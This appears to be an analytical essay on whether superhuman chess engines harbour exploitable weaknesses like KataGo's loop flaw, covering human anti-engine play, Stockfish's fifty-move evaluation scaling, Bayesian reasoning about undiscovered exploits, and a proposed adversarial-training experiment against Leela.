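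KataGo's doomed loops fail the test because the area outside a loop normally includes empty points that aren't its liberties, which leaves at most the inside as a vital region. Most healthy groups in the middle of a game also fail, because their owner still has to answer some of the opponent's threats. The engine therefore can't use the algorithm to recognize that a loop needs rescuing.

Wang and colleagues' patch against the pass attack relied on pass-alive groups. It worked at the end of the game, but the cyclic adversary captured the patched engine's loops of stones much earlier. Chess tablebases probably couldn't stop an attack that wins before the endgame either.

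## What the lack of a known chess exploit shows

It is tempting to treat the absence of a known exploit as evidence that strong chess engines are sound. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a strong chess engine had a weakness like KataGo's, someone would have found it by now.
2. Nobody has found one.
3. Therefore strong chess engines have no such weakness.

A weakness like KataGo's is one that lets a player who loses to amateurs beat the engine reliably. The published record supports the claim that nobody has found such a weakness in a chess engine, so the dispute is about whether someone would have found one if it existed. Some line of play almost certainly beats any given engine, and the lack of a known exploit can't be evidence against that.

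### KataGo's three quiet years

The same argument would have been wrong about KataGo at the start of 2022. The engine had been public and popular since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its errors with passing or loops before they did.

Users had found other faults in Go engines of that generation. Some engines misread ladders, a basic sequence in which one player chases a group across the board, and some went wrong in a complicated corner opening called the Flying Dagger. Developers then added countermeasures. Ladders and corner openings come up in ordinary games, so users ran into these faults without looking for them. Large loops hardly ever come up, and building one means playing for a hundred moves in a way that would lose to an amateur. Few people would try this against a superhuman engine unless they already knew it worked.

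The discovery also depended on luck. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, recalled that after patching KataGo against early passing, the team doubted that its method could beat the stronger victim. They considered cancelling the training run but let it continue because they had idle GPUs. A few days later the adversary's win rate jumped because it had found a strategy that worked. If someone had needed those GPUs, the team might have published only the passing attack and the patch that stopped it, and readers could reasonably have concluded that KataGo was safe.

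Gleave also said that when he started, about half of the people who approached him thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the other half thought such weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. Gleave thought they very probably existed but didn't know how hard they would be to find, partly because an attacker has to beat the engine's search as well as its network. Inferring from the lack of a known chess exploit that none exists requires assuming that exploits would be easy to find, which is a much stronger assumption than that they would exist.

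### People who set out to beat chess engines

Unlike KataGo, chess engines have faced a long line of opponents who deliberately played strange chess against them. Such players could exploit weaknesses in early engines. In a rapid game in Copenhagen in 1993, the Danish player Svend Hamann got a bad position against an early version of IBM's Deep Blue and still won. According to JBNielsen's computer-chess forum post *24 February 1993*, later analysis showed that the machine had needed only a few more seconds to avoid its mistakes. Faster hardware fixes that kind of weakness even if nobody understands it.

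The world champions who played computers over the next decade tried to avoid sharp tactics. In 1997 Garry Kasparov opened with unusual moves to take Deep Blue out of its stored openings. This backfired, and he lost the match. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz by building advantages too slowly for its search to detect. He then lost one game to a blunder and another after sacrificing a piece for an attack, and the match ended 4–4.

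The most successful method was to block the position with pawns, and Nakamura's 2008 win over Rybka is the best-known example. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, recalls that Nakamura and other masters first used blocked positions to scrape draws against the engine. They improved by trial and error, while the engine, like the frozen KataGo that the Go adversaries trained against, repeated the same strategic mistakes from game to game.

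Each player had three minutes for the whole game. Once the pawns had locked, Nakamura gave up two rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka made a serious mistake by moving a pawn to avoid a fifty-move draw. It was also very short of time and missed a chance to set up a fortress. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops as a joke, and gave checkmate on move 271. This wasn't quite an exploit of the kind known in Go, because Nakamura was one of the best blitz players in the world, not an amateur.

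Blocking the position to draw worked more often. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) quotes a reader who had watched Nakamura, rated 3300 on a chess server, play very fast games there against a computer rated 3600. Nakamura gave up material to block the position and then drew by the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. A player rated 300 points lower should score about 15 percent, so one who regularly drew would score more than three times that.

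Mackenzie had drawn a game like this by accident. He was playing Fritz 7, weakened to a rating of 2400, and had lost two rooks for lesser pieces, but the engine let him block the position and agreed to a draw on move 192. When he gave a position from this game to Fritz 9 at full strength, it still evaluated White as 2.6 pawns ahead after 15 minutes, though a human could see within seconds that White could not break through.

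Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a Colombian player, has spent decades on this style of chess. Posting as Father (2021), he writes in *Where is Father famous anti computer chess player* that he once scored above 40 percent against engines on the Playchess server, even in slow games, and that his results got much worse after the engine Rybka appeared. In 2021 he posted several wins on Lichess against Stockfish level 8, a limited-strength setting of the engine.

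Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, examined these wins in the same thread and attributed them to Lichess's settings. Level 8 takes about one second per move, so in a one-minute game it runs out of time after about 60 moves and starts to play badly. In a game with an extra second per move, the engine resigned after move 150 although it was much better. In *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position?!?!?!*, top_igrok_best recommends the same trick, closing the position and holding out until move 151.

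### How developers reduced the weakness

Mackenzie suggested that programmers could write a routine to detect blocked positions, but saw that it would be hard to decide when a nearly blocked position should count. Stockfish's developers used a simpler method. The engine lowers its evaluation the longer a game goes without a capture or a pawn move, so it doesn't need to recognize a blockade.

In September 2019, Nicolet applied this to endgames (Nicolet 2019, *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*). He noticed that after a few aimless moves Stockfish would "panic a little bit" and try to move a pawn or exchange a piece to keep its advantage. He changed the rule in May 2020 because in several recent games a pawn move had turned a blocked position into a lost endgame (Nicolet 2020, *Dev Builds » 20200514-1834*), which is close to what happened to Rybka. In January 2021 he extended the idea to closed positions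 in general (Nicolet 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210130-1220*).

The rule was still in the engine in November 2025. Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, quotes the line of code, which amounts to

$$
v_{\text{new}}=v\left(1-\frac{r}{212}\right).
$$

Here $v$ is the evaluation and $r$ is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. An advantage of 2.6 pawns shrinks to about 2.4 after 20 plies and 1.6 after 80, so the engine still shows a clear advantage shortly before the fifty-move rule turns the game into a draw. This scaling makes lines with a pawn move score higher by comparison, so the search examines them sooner, while the engine may still have time to choose a good one. It doesn't enable the engine to recognize a fortress.

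Neural networks probably helped more. For a while Stockfish used both its old hand-written evaluation and a slower network. Next Chess Move's *Use NNUE more for fortresses* describes a change that made the engine rely more on the network when it had extra material but was making no progress. In *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler was surprised that Stockfish defended even better with the network than the old version had. Stockfish 16 dropped the hand-written evaluation in June 2023, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

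No documented human method beats a current engine at full strength. On August 4, 2021, Restrepo himself lost a five-minute game in 27 moves to Stockfish 14 running on six processor cores. In the days of Stockfish 5, the grandmaster Naroditsky had already written in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a short match.

It is less certain that no exploit can produce draws. Kaufman said in 2021 that Restrepo could sometimes draw with Stockfish by blocking the position. Kaufman was fairly sure that this would fail against Komodo if its contempt setting, which makes the engine avoid draws, was high enough. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method against the 2026 versions of Stockfish. If a player who lost to ordinary club players could still draw regularly with Stockfish, the claim that nobody has found an exploit would be only partly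 true.

This history counts in favor of chess engines, because determined people found a real weakness and developers made it much harder to use. But most of it concerns evaluations that engines no longer use. Stockfish has relied entirely on neural networks for a little over three years, since mid-2023, about as long as KataGo had been public before anyone attacked it successfully. People have also had less reason to look for weaknesses since engines became unbeatable.

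### Engines that test each other

Chess engines now play mostly against other engines. According to *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on Leela's transformer networks, the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Each test compares a new version of Stockfish with a slightly older one. The change for fortresses passed its longer test by winning 157 more games than it lost out of 29,768, 89 percent of which were draws. Its opponent was a nearly identical engine, not a player trying to build a fortress, so a change that made Stockfish better against itself but worse against such a player could also pass.

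Tournaments give engines more varied opponents. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50* (2025) reports that Stockfish led Leela by 20 wins to 11 after 50 games, with 19 draws. Leela has also beaten Stockfish in a cup final. These engines search differently, so each may punish errors that the other's search misses. But both try to win by playing good moves, and neither spends a hundred moves preparing a trap from a lost position.

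Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero may misjudge the same positions, because Stockfish has trained on data from the Leela project since version 14, released in July 2021. Matches between engines may not reveal a shared weakness. In Go, KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after relatively little training, but all three engines misjudged loops of stones. Their matches didn't reveal this because none of them tried to surround a loop.

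### How much the silence should count

Suppose someone thinks there is a probability $p$ that a chess exploit exists, and that the effort so far had a probability $d$ of finding it if it did. If nobody has found one, Bayes' rule gives

$$
P(\text{exists}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)} .
$$

If $p=0.7$ and the effort had a 10 percent chance of finding an exploit that exists, the probability that one exists falls to 0.63/0.93, or about 68 percent. If the effort had a 90 percent chance, the probability falls to 0.07/0.37, or about 19 percent. Bringing it below 5 percent would take an effort with about a 98 percent chance. Two people who disagree only about $d$ can therefore draw very different conclusions from the lack of a known exploit.

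Repeated efforts increase $d$ only if they differ from each other. Ten independent searches, each with a 10 percent chance of finding the exploit, would together have a 65 percent chance, but ten thousand games between two similar engines may barely increase $d$.

How much the lack of a known exploit shows also depends on how hard an exploit would be to find. Suppose the 70 percent consists of a 35 percent chance of an exploit that people could find through play and a 35 percent chance of one that only a trained attacker could find. If decades of human play would have had a 90 percent chance of finding the first kind, and the effort so far only a 10 percent chance of finding the second, then the lack of a known exploit lowers the first probability to about 5 percent and raises the second to about 48 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, but the loop weakness in Go engines was of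 the second kind, since no human found it without a trained attacker.

The effort on record differs between the two games as follows.

| | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | KataGo for three years before the attack | Engines for decades, but Stockfish without hand-written evaluation only since 2023 |
| People deliberately playing strangely to win | Few on record before 2022 | Many, including Nakamura and Restrepo |
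| Developers' tests | Games between KataGo networks | Over 10,000 Stockfish tests a year, against earlier versions |
| Trained attackers against superhuman engines | Several, mostly using 5 to 26 percent of the victim's training compute | None published |

Chess is ahead in every row of the table except the last, which covers the kind of effort that found the weaknesses in Go. The only published attempt in chess, by DeepMind in 2020, lasted a day and targeted a much weaker agent. Human effort can't easily make up the difference. The cyclic adversary needed about a million games, while a person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play about 73,000. People learn far more from each game, as Pelrine showed by picking up the attack from game records, but they tend to give up on a plan that loses every time, as the adversary's did at first.

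### What researchers and developers have concluded

Wang and colleagues don't claim that their result carries over to chess. They chose KataGo as a hard target, but acknowledge that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable and suggest attacking strong programs in other games to find out.

Tseng and colleagues lean further toward a general weakness, which they suspect comes from either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. Leela would be at risk in either case, while Stockfish, which isn't trained that way, would be at risk mainly if the cause is deep learning. Chess could still have some protection of its own under either explanation.

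In an online discussion with Gleave about the Go attacks, one participant called the attack a curiosity and expected new training to fix the problem with loops. Another replied that if no more weaknesses turned up, it might be because hardly anyone had an incentive to look for them. Tseng and colleagues later found at least one more, which the gift attack exploits.

Kaufman's comments are the closest thing to a chess developer's view. He took the weakness with blocked positions seriously, but thought an engine could largely avoid it with the right settings, and he attributed the supposed wins to how Lichess ran Stockfish. This reasonably explains what human players had achieved, but he wasn't discussing attackers that train on a copy of the engine. The developers of Stockfish and Leela don't appear to have published a view on such attackers.

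### An experiment that would settle more

A serious attempt to attack a chess engine would tell us more than further years without a known exploit. The best first victim is a current Leela network, because an attacker can predict its moves with little compute. Researchers would freeze the network and give it a fixed number of visits per move instead of a fixed time, so that time pressure or a clock-management bug couldn't decide games. They would also turn off automatic resignation and play every game to its end.

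Beating Leela without search would not be enough. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a Lichess bot that used only Leela's policy network and reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best humans. The main results should therefore come from games in which Leela searches at least several hundred positions per move, and researchers should then increase this in steps to a million or more.

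The curriculum could follow the one used in Go, starting against an early Leela network without search, moving through later networks, and then playing against Leela with more search. Because an attacker that learns to draw may never learn to win, one version of the attacker could train with draws scored as −0.5 and another with the usual 0. Both should train from many balanced openings and play their test games from openings they have never seen. Otherwise an attacker might memorize one game that Leela loses, since Leela varies its moves very little.

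The researchers should fix the compute budget in advance, for example at 25 percent of the compute used to train the victim, and publish results at 1, 5 and 15 percent. They should not stop early just because the win rate is flat, given that the Go run was nearly cancelled. They should train several attackers from different random weights, in case some get stuck. They should also reward the attackers for finding new ways to win, so that one shallow trick doesn't hide a deeper one.

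Researchers should report wins, draws and losses separately. Suppose the attacker wins 30 percent of its games, draws 50 percent and loses 20 percent, playing each color equally often. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, its average score is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the victim's exploitability is at least about 0.1. An attacker that draws every game gives a bound of 0 however weak it is, so researchers should also compare the attacker's score with the score predicted by its rating against ordinary opponents. With a draw worth half a point, a player rated 1,000 points below the victim should score about 0.3 percent of the available points. If it drew one game in ten and lost the rest, it would score 5 percent, about 16 times as much.

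The non-transitivity test would use human club players and a version of Stockfish weakened to their level as its baseline. The researchers should also give the game records to a strong human player to see whether that player can win the same way, as Pelrine did in Go.

A failed attack would need a control to be informative. The researchers could train copies of Leela to misjudge some rare kind of position, a different one in each copy, and see how often the attacker found the planted weakness within the same budget. This would give a rough measure of $d$. If the attacker found eight out of ten planted weaknesses but none in the original Leela, a prior of 70 percent would fall to 0.14/0.44, or about 32 percent. Natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true figure would probably be somewhat higher.
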